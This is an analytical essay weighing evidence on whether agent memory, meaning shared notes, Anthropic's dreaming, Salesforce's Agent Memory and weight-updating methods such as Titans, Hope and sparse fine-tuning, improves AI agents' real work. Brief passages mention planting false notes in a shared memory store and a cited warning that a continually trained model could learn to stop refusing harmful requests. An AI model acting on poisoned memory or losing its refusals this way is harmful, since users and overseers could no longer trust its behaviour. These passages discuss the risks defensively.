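According to Anthropic's *Dreams*, a developer starts a dream by choosing one memory store and between 1 and 100 past sessions, and can add instructions, such as to ignore one-off problems. A model copies the store and reads the session transcripts. In the copy, it merges duplicates, replaces outdated entries with the latest value, and adds new patterns it finds. This takes from a few minutes to a few hours. The original store doesn't change, so the developer can compare the two and then attach the new one to future sessions or delete it. A company can also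 let dreams update the memory automatically. Dreaming is still a research preview.

jc-aiwiki's *Memory and dreaming for self-learning agents*, a set of notes on a talk by an Anthropic product manager, describes a demonstration. A company's agents were investigating alerts from a dispatch service. The first agent wrote down its findings, so when the same alert returned a few minutes later, the next agent could skip most of the investigation. Overnight, a dream read a week of sessions and noticed that many of the alerts had come exactly 60 seconds after a spike in processor use elsewhere, which suggested a fault in how one program retried failed requests. No agent could have seen that pattern from its own session. This goes beyond storing facts, and is a simple form of learning from experience, though a prepared demonstration can't show how often dreams find something so useful.

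### Rakuten's 97 percent

Three accounts of Rakuten's results differ in what they count.

| Account | What fell | By how much | Cost | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* | First-pass errors | 97% | 27% lower | 34% lower |
| Anthropic's *Inside Rakuten’s plan to turn every employee into a builder* | Initial critical errors, in a pilot | 97% | More than 30% lower | More than 30% lower |
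| jc-aiwiki | First-pass mistakes by internal knowledge agents | 90% | Lower | Shorter |

Critical errors are presumably only some of all first-pass errors, so the first two accounts may describe different measurements. The gap between 97 and 90 percent also matters more than it seems, because a 97 percent reduction leaves 3 of every 100 errors and a 90 percent reduction leaves 10. The lower figure could be a mistake in the talk or in the notes.

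None of the accounts gives the number of tasks, the error rate before memory, or the instructions that the agents without memory had. Suppose agents made 100 errors before the pilot, and 97 of them came from entering dates in the wrong format in one internal system. A single line in the instructions would have prevented all 97, and memory would have saved an engineer from writing it. If the 100 errors instead had 100 different causes, and the agents avoided 97 of them on unfamiliar jobs, they would have become far better at their work.

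Rakuten's own description fits the first case better. Yusuke Kaji, who manages its AI for business, told Anthropic that the agents avoid "mistakes they have already seen." That is still very useful to a company with over 70 businesses, where nobody could write every such line by hand. It also partly answers Patel's complaint that he could only keep rewriting the instructions. Anthropic describes a similar benefit at Netflix, where agents carry corrections from one session to the next without anyone updating the prompts. Wisedocs, another customer in the same announcement, reports the more modest gain of checking documents 30 percent faster.

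Kaji has been just as enthusiastic about new models. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* gives his reasons for calling Claude Fable 5 a step change for long-running agents, and reports that the work he can hand to an agent has grown across nearly a dozen model launches. So even Rakuten, the customer with the most striking memory result, gives better models much of the credit.

### Six times how many?

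Anthropic reports that completion rates in Harvey's tests rose about sixfold with dreaming, as agents remembered how to get around problems with certain file types and tools. According to jc-aiwiki, the test was one of Harvey's own legal benchmarks. Neither account gives the starting rate, but if the rise was a full sixfold, the agents completed at most one task in six without dreaming, since a completion rate can't exceed 100 percent.

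Within that limit, what a sixfold rise means depends heavily on the starting rate. The starting rates below are invented, and the last column uses an assumed earlier trend of 2 percentage points a month.

| Before | After | Gain in points | Failures left per 100 tasks | Months of progress at the old rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 5 | 94 | 2.5 |
| 5% | 30% | 25 | 70 | 12.5 |
| 15% | 90% | 75 | 10 | 37.5 |

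An agent whose success rate rose from 5 to 30 percent would still fail most of the time, so a lawyer would have to check all its work and redo most of it. One that went from 15 to 90 percent could take over much of the work. Both gains are sixfold, but by the method AI Impacts uses, the second is three times as large as the first.

Low starting rates are normal in this field. Blockchain News (2026) describes a public benchmark that Harvey released in May 2026, with over 1,200 legal tasks and 75,000 grading criteria. An agent passes a task only if it meets every criterion. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, passed 7.1 percent of the tasks. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) applies the same rule to a private set of 120 tasks.

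Harvey may have measured its sixfold rise on a different test, but all-or-nothing grading shows how a small improvement can produce a large multiple. The public benchmark has about 62 criteria per task. If an agent meets each with probability p, and the criteria are independent, its chance of passing is

p⁶²

When p is 95.8 percent, the agent passes 7 percent of tasks. When p is 98.6 percent, it passes 42 percent, six times as many. Real criteria aren't independent, since an agent that can't save a document in the right format may fail all of them at once. That dependence would make a large multiple even easier to reach, because one remembered workaround could let the agent pass every task that needs the format.

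In that case, missing knowledge really would have kept the agent's legal skills from being useful, but an engineer could have supplied that knowledge in a sentence. If the agents dreamed about the same tasks they later repeated, part of the gain would also have come from practicing the test tasks. A more informative test would give the same model new tasks under three conditions: no memory, a list of workarounds written by an engineer, and dreaming.

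### How much of a 39 percent gain came from memory

In a picture caption in *Agent memory*, Rijo (2026) credits memory with a 39 percent improvement on one of Anthropic's internal evaluations, but later explains that two features produced the gain.

Anthropic's September 2025 announcement, *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform*, describes a file-based memory tool for Claude and context editing, which deletes old tool results when the context window is nearly full. On an internal set of complex search tasks, the two features together improved performance by 39 percent over the baseline, while context editing alone improved it by 29 percent.

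If the baseline score is 100, context editing raises it to 129 and adding memory raises it to 139. Adding memory therefore improved the score by about 8 percent over context editing alone and accounted for roughly a quarter of the total gain. An agent that initially succeeded on 40 percent of the tasks would reach 51.6 percent with context editing and 55.6 percent with both. Anthropic published no result for memory alone. Memory alone might add more than 10 points to the baseline score of 100, since both features help when the context window is crowded and their benefits probably overlap.

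The evaluation also differs from learning on the job. In a long search, an agent can use a file to keep findings that would otherwise drop out of its context window, and this helps even if it never sees the file again after the search ends. Most of the improvement in this evaluation came from clearing out old text, which is a form of forgetting.

### What an experienced colleague would know

In *LongMemEval-V2*, Wu, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested whether memory gives an agent the knowledge of an experienced worker. They collected 1,540 records of agents using an online shop, its administration pages, a forum and ServiceNow, a system for office requests. From these they wrote 451 questions about page layouts, the effects of actions, the steps of common tasks, false assumptions and "gotchas", which are recurring traps that experienced workers learn to avoid. In a gotcha question, an inexperienced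 worker sends a screenshot and asks what went wrong.

Each memory system received up to about 500 past runs, or 115 million tokens, which is over a hundred times what a flagship model's context window holds. The system had to pass the relevant evidence to a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, which wrote the answer.

| Memory system | All questions | Gotchas | Time to search |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3% | 13.8% | – |
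| Search for similar passages | 38.1% | 24.2% | 0.1 seconds |
| Search for passages and notes on each run | 45.9% | 31.0% | 0.3 seconds |
| Separate searches for screens, events and notes | 57.0% | 34.5% | 26 seconds |
| Codex searching the records as files | 68.7% | 51.7% | 186 seconds |
| Codex with a guide and an index | 70.1% | 44.9% | 140 seconds |

The score without memory was near zero partly because Wu and colleagues kept only questions that leading models mostly couldn't answer from their training, so the differences between memory systems are more informative. A coding agent that searched raw files got the best results, which supports Anthropic's decision to build memory as a folder. But an agent can't consult its memory before every click if each lookup takes more than two minutes.

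Gotchas remained hard even when Codex didn't have to search for the evidence. In a separate check, Wu and colleagues gave it only the runs that contained the answer. It answered 99 percent of the layout questions correctly, but only 52 percent of the gotcha questions. It had the relevant experience but often failed to draw the right lesson, much as Claude did with the switches in Victory Road. The model was GPT-5.4-mini, and a larger one might well do better. The gotcha scores in the table come from only 29 questions, so small differences among them mean little.

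The benchmark also asks only what the agent knows about ServiceNow, without having it complete any requests there.

### Agents that copy their own mistakes

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, measured whether agents improved as they gained experience. One agent wrote code to answer questions about hospital records, another planned a car's path, and a third identified attacks on a network. Each agent worked through between 1,200 and 2,392 tasks, mostly using GPT-4o mini. Before each task, the agent retrieved similar past tasks, along with its own answers, to use as examples.

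| What the agent kept | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed set of starting examples | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Everything it did | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Work that an automatic grader approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Work that matched the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Agents that stored everything did worse than agents that learned nothing new. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to "experience-following," an agent's tendency to give a similar answer when a new task closely resembles a stored one. If the stored answer is wrong, the agent repeats the mistake and saves it, which leaves two bad examples to copy next time. The driving agent did better when the researchers replaced the stored answers with correct ones. For agents that stored everything, the gap between the versions with original and corrected answers grew as the tasks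 went on.

With careful selection, the same mechanism more than doubled success on the hospital records without any change to the model, one of the best results for memory in any of these tests. But the researchers chose which work to keep by comparing it with known correct answers, which stood in for a person checking every job. Few companies could afford to have a person check every invoice. The automatic grader, a language model, helped a great deal with hospital records but made the driving agent worse than it was with its fixed examples. Deletion also depended on accurate grading. When the researchers removed examples that had led to poor results, the network agent's score rose from 63.3 to 67.7 percent if they judged results by the correct answers, but fell from 60.7 to 53.1 percent if they used the automatic grader.

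GPT-4o mini is an old and fairly weak model, and newer ones may be better at spotting a bad example. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) tested three more recent open-weight models on simulated household chores, online shopping and science experiments. They measured the models' success on new tasks after ten rounds of practice. The results below are averages over the nine combinations of model and task type.

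| What the agent kept | Success on new tasks |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.6% |
| Records of past attempts and their outcomes | 53.5% |
| Lessons drawn from those records | 49.0% |
| Both | 49.3% |
| Records only, with fresh advice for each task, then discarded | 59.9% |

Memory clearly helped here, by up to 19 points, without a person checking the work, although the simulations told the agents whether they had succeeded. The results also show the problem with reporting improvement as a multiple, as Harvey did. The weakest model more than tripled its score on science experiments, from 9.4 to 30.6 percent. Another model's score on household chores rose only 1.4-fold, from 70.4 to 96.0 percent, but that was a larger gain in points.

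Stored lessons did worse than plain records in seven of the nine combinations. Wang and colleagues suggest that a wrong lesson can return after being deleted. Suppose the billing agents wrongly record that Harlow accepts invoices only on Fridays. They then send every invoice on a Friday, and Harlow accepts them. Someone deletes the lesson, but a model that later processes the transcripts finds a long run of invoices accepted on Fridays and writes the rule again. The only evidence for this loop is a correlation between earlier and later lessons.

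Dreaming also reads past sessions and stores the patterns it finds, so it could make the same mistake. It runs on stronger models and can check old notes against transcripts, which should help. But the transcripts about Harlow contain nothing that contradicts the rule, because no agent ever tried a Tuesday.

### What a shared memory costs

Tidying a memory uses tokens, and the benefit can be small. *SLICE-Mem* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested a memory system before and after a clean-up between sessions. On one benchmark the score rose from 46.6 to 46.7 or 47.3, depending on the model that did the cleaning, while total token use rose about sixfold. On LongMemEval the score fell from 56.8 to 56.0 percent. The clean-up only marked duplicates and outdated entries, so the test doesn't show whether agents could learn from the part of dreaming that looks for new patterns. Anthropic charges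 for dreams at its normal token rates, and the cost grows roughly in proportion to the number and length of the sessions.

Outdated notes do more harm in a shared store than in the retrieval tests described earlier, because every agent reads them. Workarounds are especially likely to stay in the store after they stop being needed. If a note tells agents to avoid a file type because a software bug makes it fail, they will keep avoiding it after the software company fixes the bug, and so never find out that it works.

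A wrong note also spreads faster than a person's bad habit. If twenty billing agents each send fifteen invoices a day, one false tax rule can cause errors in 300 invoices in one day. The firm can use the log to find the session that wrote the rule and restore the old text, but the invoices will already have been sent.

Somebody may also plant a false note, which is why OpenClaw's developers keep untrusted material out of long-term memory. i-SCOOP advises companies to make stores read-only wherever possible and to limit the scope of each editable one, for instance to a single user. This limits the damage but also restricts learning, because agents need an editable store to record lessons, and lessons in a private store can't help the other nineteen agents.

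The remaining safeguard is for people to review what agents store. If a dream changes 150 notes and each takes two minutes to check, the review takes five hours. A firm can skip this review and let the changes take effect automatically, but in experiments by Xiong and colleagues, accurate checking made memory worth having.

Some companies also have people review the agents' actions. Latent Space's *Agents Prompt People* describes Arca, a wealth-management firm whose jobs can take ten days and pass through many hands. Its agents keep a record for each client of what has happened, what comes next and who is responsible. This memory lets them follow a job from start to finish, but they can only analyze and propose. Fixed rules outside the model allow only human advisers to trade or move money, because a mistake could cost a client money.

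### Salesforce sells a collective memory

On December 3, 2026, Salesforce, whose software many companies use to track their customers, announced Agent Memory. Dotson (2026), in *Salesforce gives AI agents identities of their own and a collective memory*, explains that it saves what agents learn in conversations with employees and customers. If a customer tells a sales agent about plans to expand into Europe, a marketing agent can use that information later. Salesforce released it with Agent Identity, which controls what each agent may read and do. For example, an agent might be allowed to draft an email but need a person's approval to send it.

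Salesforce is joining a crowded market. Amazon already sells a memory service for agents, and Cloudflare began a private test of one in April, according to Rijo. Companies can now buy persistent memory for their agents from several large suppliers, so a lack of products no longer explains why agents don't do whole jobs.

The quality of what agents share may still be part of the explanation. A customer might have mentioned expanding into Europe in confidence, or as one of several options. A salesperson would probably explain that to a colleague in marketing, or say nothing. An agent that stores only "plans to expand into Europe" leaves out that context, and the marketing agent may start writing to the customer about its European launch.

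## Memory written into the model itself

ChatGPT's profiles, the notes that Claude tidies between sessions and Salesforce's shared records are all text that a model reads before or during a job. Someone who still believes memory is the missing piece can reply that agents need a different kind of memory. On this view, people get better at a job because the work changes them, not because they keep a file about it, and an agent won't have memory in the full sense until its work changes its weights.

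Patel takes this position in a June 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast essay, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. He doesn't think "you can accumulate new skills by passing yourself notes." Dan Biderman, who co-founded the startup Engram to work on the problem, takes a milder view in the Sequoia Capital interview *Memory and Continual Learning*. He would keep the notes, but points out that people also come back to work the next day with some new intuition about where to look.

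If they are right, weak results from notes are not strong evidence against the argument that long-term memory is the missing piece. But the argument then depends on a technology that has hardly been used outside research labs.

### Why training on each day's work is hard

Suppose the billing firm trains its agent every night on that day's invoices. Each training step changes the weights like this:

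new weights = old weights − step size × gradient of the error on today's invoices

The gradient is the direction in which the error rises fastest, so a step the opposite way makes the agent better at today's invoices. The formula doesn't protect anything else the model knows. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues, 2026) explains that the main layers of a standard model use every weight to process every token, so a change that helps with Harlow may also slightly alter how the model translates French. After enough steps, older abilities can collapse, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. They first saw it in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, according to *Transformer*.

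One remedy for catastrophic forgetting is to mix old training data with the new. This works, but the developer has to keep the old data and retrain the model on more of it as the model gains experience. Another remedy, called LoRA, freezes the model and trains an add-on that takes up no more storage than a short phone video but is too small to hold large changes in skill. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, is more optimistic, and calls the problem "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*.

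Even a model that forgot nothing would struggle to learn from one customer, because training gets so little out of each example. Patel illustrates this with Meta's Llama 3 70B. Its developers trained 70 billion weights of 16 bits each on 15 trillion tokens, which leaves

(70 billion × 16) / 15 trillion = 0.075 bits of weights per token

While the model reads, its KV cache grows by 320 kilobytes per token, about 35 million times the storage its weights provide per token of training data. The ratio measures storage rather than understanding, but it suggests why a model can use a single email in its context window and hardly learn from the same email in training.

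The third difficulty is cost. Llama 3.1 405B has 810 gigabytes of weights at two bytes each, so each customer's separate copy would fill the memory of more than ten H100 processors. Small add-ons avoid most of this expense. But when the developer releases a better model, weight changes made for the old one generally won't work with it, so the firm has to train again, whereas it could move a file of notes in seconds.

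A model is also harder to keep safe if its weights keep changing. Developers test a model before release on the assumption that it will stay the same. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* warns that a model that reliably refuses a harmful request might later learn to frame it differently and stop refusing. Users could also teach it bad habits on purpose. Someone can find and delete a false rule in the billing agent's notes, but there is no equally easy way to remove one from the weights.

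### Titans stores what it didn't expect

Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, describe a design from Google Research that leaves most of the model alone and adds a small network that keeps training as the model reads. For each piece of input, the model computes a key k and a value v, much as attention does. The memory network M tries to produce the value from the key, and its error is

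error = |M(k) − v|²

A large error means that the input was unexpected, and so worth storing. The network then updates its own weights:

Sₜ = η Sₜ₋₁ − θ × (gradient of the error)

Mₜ = (1 − α) Mₜ₋₁ + Sₜ

S is a running total of recent surprise, and θ sets the size of each step. η carries some surprise forward, so the network also stores what comes just after a surprising event. α is the share of the old memory that fades at each step. During ordinary training, the model learns how to set θ, η and α for each input.

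Suppose the memory has a single weight, which starts at 0 and should turn a key of 1 into a value of 1. With θ at 0.25 and the other two factors at 0, the weight moves to 0.5 the first time the pair appears, to 0.75 the second time, and to 0.875 the third. So the first message about Harlow's order numbers changes the memory most, and each repetition changes it half as much as the message before it.

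The models were tiny by current standards, with 170 million to 760 million weights. At the largest size, the two best versions of Titans averaged 52.5 percent on a set of common-sense and reading tests, compared with 48.6 percent for a standard model and 51.4 percent for the best rival. The gap was far larger on long texts. In the hardest of three needle-in-a-haystack tests, the best version found the item hidden in 16,000 tokens of text 95.2 percent of the time. Three rival designs that also compress what they read never found it. Forgetting also helped, since accuracy on long texts fell from 92.7 to 85.6 percent without it.

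But these are tests of reading one long text. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025), a later paper that shares three authors with Titans, states that what such a memory picks up doesn't persist once the context is gone. A billing agent built this way could still use Harlow's rule at the end of a long Monday, but would start Tuesday without it unless the firm saved the altered network. Saving it would be easy, because the network stays the same size however much it reads, but it's unclear whether it would still work well after months of updates.

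An independent test gives some reason for doubt. In *Titans Revisited*, Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025) rebuilt the design from its published description because Google had released no code. The memory improved a ranking score on a film recommendation task from 0.34 to 0.44. But when they froze the rest of the model and let only the memory keep learning from news articles, accuracy changed only in the fourth decimal place after 50 passes, and slowly got worse with more training. They suspect that the frozen parts couldn't use what the memory had learned. They worked with short texts and limited hardware, so a larger version might do better.

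### Hope updates its parts at different speeds

*Nested Learning* describes a standard language model as having only two speeds. Attention adapts to every new token, while the weights that hold long-term knowledge stay fixed. The paper's design, Hope, adds speeds in between through a chain of blocks, each of which collects corrections for a set number of tokens and then applies them all at once.

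Suppose one block updates every 500 tokens, another every 5,000 and a third every 50,000. The fastest picks up Harlow's rule within a conversation, but later conversations soon overwrite it. The slowest changes mainly in response to patterns that last. If the fast block loses something useful, a slower one may still have it and help restore it. Hope also learns to adjust how it updates itself, which Titans leaves mostly fixed.

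The largest Hope model built from scratch had 1.3 billion weights, according to *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*. The researchers also put the multi-speed blocks into an existing 8-billion-weight Llama model. In one experiment, models had to learn two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. A standard model largely forgot the first language when it started on the second. A model with three speeds did nearly as well as if it had studied only one language. A version of Hope trained for the task answered over 90 percent of questions about facts scattered through 10 million tokens, but standard models still did better at recalling facts from short texts.

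Learning a second language without losing the first is closer to learning on the job than finding a hidden sentence is, but it is still far from six months of billing. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the method is "probably just making the model forget a little bit less," and added that people still have to prepare the data. When an investor asked Behrouz whether the work might already be enough for continual learning, he said he doubted it.

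### Changing 500 slots out of a million

Sparse memory fine-tuning comes closest to what the billing firm would want, because the changes are meant to last. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) replaced one of the 22 main layers in a model with 1.3 billion weights with a table of a million slots. Each token uses only a few dozen slots, so the researchers could update those that mattered for a new fact, leaving the rest unchanged.

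The difficulty is that some of those slots also do general work, such as handling grammar. To avoid them, the method scores each slot i by

score(i) = (uses of i / uses of all slots) × log( (N + 1) / (n(i) + 1) )

Uses are counted in the new text. N is the number of samples of ordinary text, here 1,000, and n(i) is how many of those samples also used the slot. If a slot accounts for 5 percent of uses in the new text but appears in all 1,000 samples, the logarithm is 0, so the slot scores 0 and doesn't change. A slot that accounts for 2 percent of uses but appears in only 9 samples scores about 0.09. Training changes only the 500 slots with the highest scores.

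Lin and colleagues trained the model on 1,000 trivia facts in sequence, then measured how far its score fell on a separate set of general knowledge questions.

| Method | What training changed | Fall in the older score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | All the weights | 89% |
| LoRA | A small add-on | 71% |
| Sparse memory fine-tuning | 500 slots at each step | 11% |

The sparse method learned the new facts at least as well as the others, so this is a large improvement. But a working agent would keep learning. If every further thousand facts lowered the older score by another 11 percent of what remained, it would be down to 31 percent of its starting level after ten thousand facts, though the loss might level off instead. The researchers also had to reword each fact many times to fill a batch of 64 examples, whereas an agent can save a fact in a note by writing it once.

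Goyal and colleagues added similar tables to an existing model with half a billion weights. Removing the old layers damaged the model, so they first had to retrain it on general conversations. After that it learned new facts quickly and forgot little, while ordinary fine-tuning made it worse at mathematics. The best way to choose slots depended on the data.

These experiments mostly test whether a model can answer questions about facts, which it can already do with notes. Jessy Lin, who led the sparse memory study and later co-founded Engram with Biderman, thinks facts and skills can't be neatly separated. In the Sequoia Capital interview, she argues that someone who has to look up every basic fact won't get far in a chain of reasoning. That is plausible, but neither study shows an agent getting better at a job because its weights changed.

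### Products that learn from use

Cursor Tab, which suggests edits as a programmer types, does update its weights from use. Patel reports that it handles more than 400 million requests a day and learns from which suggestions people accept. It can learn this way because all its users teach it the same thing. Patel knew of no released product that learned different things for different users.

Engram is trying to build one. It trains a separate model for each team, mostly by adding small trained components based on the team's documents and the team's feedback to agents. It is working with Notion, Microsoft and Harvey, the legal AI company. Biderman says that such a model can need a hundredth as many tokens, because it doesn't have to keep rereading the company's files. The interview includes no test results. Engram needs access to a model's weights, so open-weight models are easiest for it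 to use.

Companies can already pay to adapt some commercial models. Google, for example, lets customers train add-ons for Gemini. But someone has to choose the data and start the training, so the model doesn't learn just by doing the work. As of December 2026, no company appears to have announced a product based on Titans or Hope, though one could use such methods without saying so.

### Patel's case for returning lessons to the weights

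In his June essay, Patel first estimates that AI companies use 30 to 50 percent of their computing power to run models for customers, and that this work does almost nothing to improve the models. He sees this as a waste, because a model doing this work could learn how organizations really operate and what mistakes it tends to make. He compares today's models to a brilliant graduate student who is given more and more case studies but is never allowed to take an internship.

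He doesn't think a longer context window would be enough. A KV cache that grew with every lesson would become unmanageable, and he argues that people understand things partly because they compress their experience. Training a model to reproduce a transcript of its day's work would be no better, since nobody improves at a job by reciting what happened.

The method he finds most promising is on-policy self-distillation. Suppose the agent has spent a week on Harlow's account and still has the whole week in its context window. When it drafts an invoice, it assigns a 95 percent probability to adding an order number. Without that week in context, the same model assigns 10 percent. Training adjusts the model's weights until its predictions without the week in context resemble its predictions with it. The two sets of predictions are compared at every token, which is far more informative than one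 grade for the whole job. The method needs no outside judge of what was right, so it also passes on mistakes. If the agent wrongly concluded during the week that Harlow accepts invoices only on Fridays, the new weights will contain that rule too.

Patel also suggests a more speculative method, in which the model builds simulations of its work and practices in them. He calls this dreaming, but unlike the products of that name, it would change the model's weights. His precedent is EfficientZero, a system that plays dozens of imagined Atari games for each real one. Because of this practice, it would probably beat a human novice after two hours with a new game, but an office is much harder to simulate than an Atari game.

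He imagines that by the end of 2027, an AI might work beside someone for a week and get a thumbs up or down. If the week went well, the shared model would absorb what the AI had learned, and every user would benefit. This might work for general skills, such as noticing when a dispute is coming, but it works badly for Harlow's rule, which other firms have no use for and Harlow may not want them to know. Lin similarly argues that each team should have its own model because much of what people want a model to learn is private or conflicts with how someone else works.

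Patel has since become much more optimistic about AI in general. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, because he thinks AI will soon automate AI research. He still thinks models are held back by missing learning abilities. GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, he says in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, but "it can't be my video editor." His forecast no longer requires people to solve learning on the job first, since automated researchers might do it. Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra is among those who think this problem could still be a barrier. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, he says that if there is no superintelligence in 2036, which he considers unlikely, the most likely explanation would include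 unsolved continual learning.

### A shorter path, or no need for one?

*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* uses "overhang" to mean the potential that goes unused because models can't transfer lessons from the context window to their weights. If a method like Titans or Hope made this possible at full scale, a model could gain skills over long projects without losing information through repeated compaction. The essay suggests that this could be a turning point like the arrival of reasoning models. The length of tasks that AI can complete, as measured by METR, had been doubling every seven months, and from 2024 it doubled every four to five months.

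That comparison implies that AI would pull ahead of the earlier trend gradually. At one doubling every four and a half months, a year would bring nearly 19 months of progress at the old rate, a lead of about seven months that would grow each year. The essay also allows for a sudden jump if continual learning is the main bottleneck. One commenter objects that the bottleneck may be data, because models train on books and documents that rarely show anyone failing, getting feedback and improving.

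The opposing argument is that updating the weights is unnecessary. People have to store lessons in their brains because they can hold only a few things in mind at once, but a model can hold several books in its context window. It could keep short notes there and longer documentation in files, while developers leave gains in general ability to the next model. Developers could train models to write better notes by rewarding them when a fresh copy does well with those notes, with a small penalty for length.

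Would the notes fit? Suppose a model has a window of a million tokens and needs half of it for the current task. If it does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of notes on each, it has

500,000 / 10,000 = 50 days

before the space runs out. Then a better model arrives, rewrites the notes more briefly and carries on.

The replacement would have to come on time. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.1 in September, a gap of well over 50 days. If the new model cut the notes by half, it would free only 25 days' worth of space, and repeated halving would eventually lose information. A longer window would help, but at OpenAI's prices for GPT-6 Astra, even half a million tokens of notes would cost $10 to load and $1 at each later step.

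But 10,000 tokens a day is a deliberately high estimate. It is roughly 7,500 words, more than most people learn by heart in a year. If most notes were pointers to longer files, the agent might add 1,000 tokens a day, and the space would last 500 days. Notes are therefore unlikely to fail for lack of space in a job that depends on facts and procedures. Choosing the right notes and applying them is harder than fitting them in, as the Pokémon agents and the company agents showed, though newer models have become better at both.

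The two arguments differ most on skill. Notes and better models may be enough if a good biller only needs to know many specific facts, but notes will fall short, however much space they have, if billing also takes a feel for the work that nobody can write down. To find out, someone could give two copies of the same model the same six months of work, letting one keep notes and updating the other's weights every night, then test both on new clients. At present, notes have the better record in real use, while the case for updating weights rests on evidence from small models and a reasonable guess about how skill works.

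### The breakthrough forecast for early 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, put dates on such advances. In January 2027, its fictional leading company has a model that never finishes training and gets new weights every day. In March, the company's AI researchers find a way for a model to pass its internal states forward instead of writing its thoughts as text, which gives it a richer memory while it reasons. Only the daily training resembles the on-the-job learning Patel wants, and much of the training data comes from the previous day's model rather than from one customer's office.

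As of December 2026, those dates are one and three months away. Public models get new weights every few months, but outsiders can't tell how often companies update their internal models. AI has begun to speed up AI research, as predicted in the scenario, but there is no public sign of the memory breakthrough. According to METR, Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as a year ago, mostly because the company uses AI in its research.

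## Whether value jumped when memory arrived

Methods that change a model's weights are barely used outside research, but other kinds of memory have been reaching users since 2023. If memory were the missing piece, at least one of those releases should have produced a large gain in value.

| Case | When | What arrived | Best measured effect | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | From 2023 | Search over stored notes and chats | Correct answers about past messages: 93%, against 17% without memory | Strong for recall, weak for finished work |
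| Long context windows | February 2024 | Room for a million tokens | Combining six scattered facts: 83% correct, against 25% for a retrieval product | Good for recall, thin for whole jobs |
| Personal assistants | April 2024, April 2025, June 2026 | A list of facts, then insights from all past chats, then a written profile | Recall of facts about the user rose from 68% to 83% | Weak; OpenAI's own tests |
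| Agents that run for weeks | 2025 | Scratchpads, knowledge bases, map labels | Small gains from labels in Pokémon | Weak; few runs |
| Coding agents | Standard format in August 2025 | Instruction files | Success up 2.4%, possibly by chance, at 19% more cost | Moderate; controlled tests |
| Company agents | April 2026 | Shared notes that agents edit | Success on new simulated tasks: 60%, against 41% without memory | Fair in simulations, weak for customers' reports |
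| Memory in the weights | 2025, in research | Models that update a few weights at a time | Learning 1,000 facts cost 11% of an older score instead of 89% | Weak; small models |

Memory improved agents' recall far more than their finished work, partly because an agent without memory scores near zero on questions about the past but can already do much of an ordinary task.

The cases differ most in where the necessary knowledge was before memory was added. A coding agent could find most of it in the code, and a ChatGPT user could type it in. The company agents had to discover it, because nobody had written down which tools fail on which files. The Pokémon agents also had to discover things, but they often had no quick way to check a note, so they kept false ones for days. Memory increased the amount of finished work most in simulated chores, shopping and science experiments, where the agent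 lacked the knowledge at first and learned after each attempt whether it had succeeded. Memory may help most when both conditions hold. Seven cases with seven different measures can't establish this, but it would explain why similar text files helped much more in some cases than in others.

### Four broad measures on one timeline

Tests of a single product can miss a change in what AI is worth overall. METR's time horizon is a broader measure. It is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR has skilled people do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve to the model's results:

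chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For Claude Opus 4.6, h is about 12 hours, but the model's success rate is 80 percent on tasks of about 70 minutes, which makes b about 0.6. If the curve held for longer tasks, the model would complete a 40-hour task about one time in three.

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields. Revenue, the measure Patel favors, covers everything customers will pay for.

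| Period | Memory releases | Time horizon | Other measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Auto-GPT with a vector database | A few minutes (GPT-4) | Anthropic's revenue goes from zero to $100 million |
| 2024 | Million-token windows; ChatGPT's list of facts | Under an hour (o1) | Anthropic's revenue reaches $1 billion; leading companies' combined revenue grows 3.2-fold |
| January–June 2025 | ChatGPT draws on all past chats | 1 hour 50 minutes (o3) | – |
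| July–December 2025 | Standard format for instruction files; Claude's memory tool | 2 hours 17 minutes (GPT-5); 4 hours 50 minutes (Claude Opus 4.5) | Anthropic's revenue reaches $9–10 billion; combined revenue grows 4.7-fold over the year; best agent completes 2.5% of the Remote Labor Index |
| January–June 2026 | OpenClaw's surge; shared memory and dreaming for Claude agents; ChatGPT's written profile | About 12 hours (Claude Opus 4.6) | Combined revenue grows at an eightfold annual rate |
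| July–December 2026 | Salesforce's Agent Memory | About a work week (GPT-6 Astra) | Gemini 4 Argon scores 166 on Epoch's index, just behind two other models |

The time horizons come from different versions of METR's test. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* records a correction in March 2026 and a warning in May that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. METR added longer tasks in November, but most of its human completion times for them are estimates, according to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which is also the source of the GPT-6 Astra figure. The Claude Opus 4.5 figure comes from AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview with a METR researcher.

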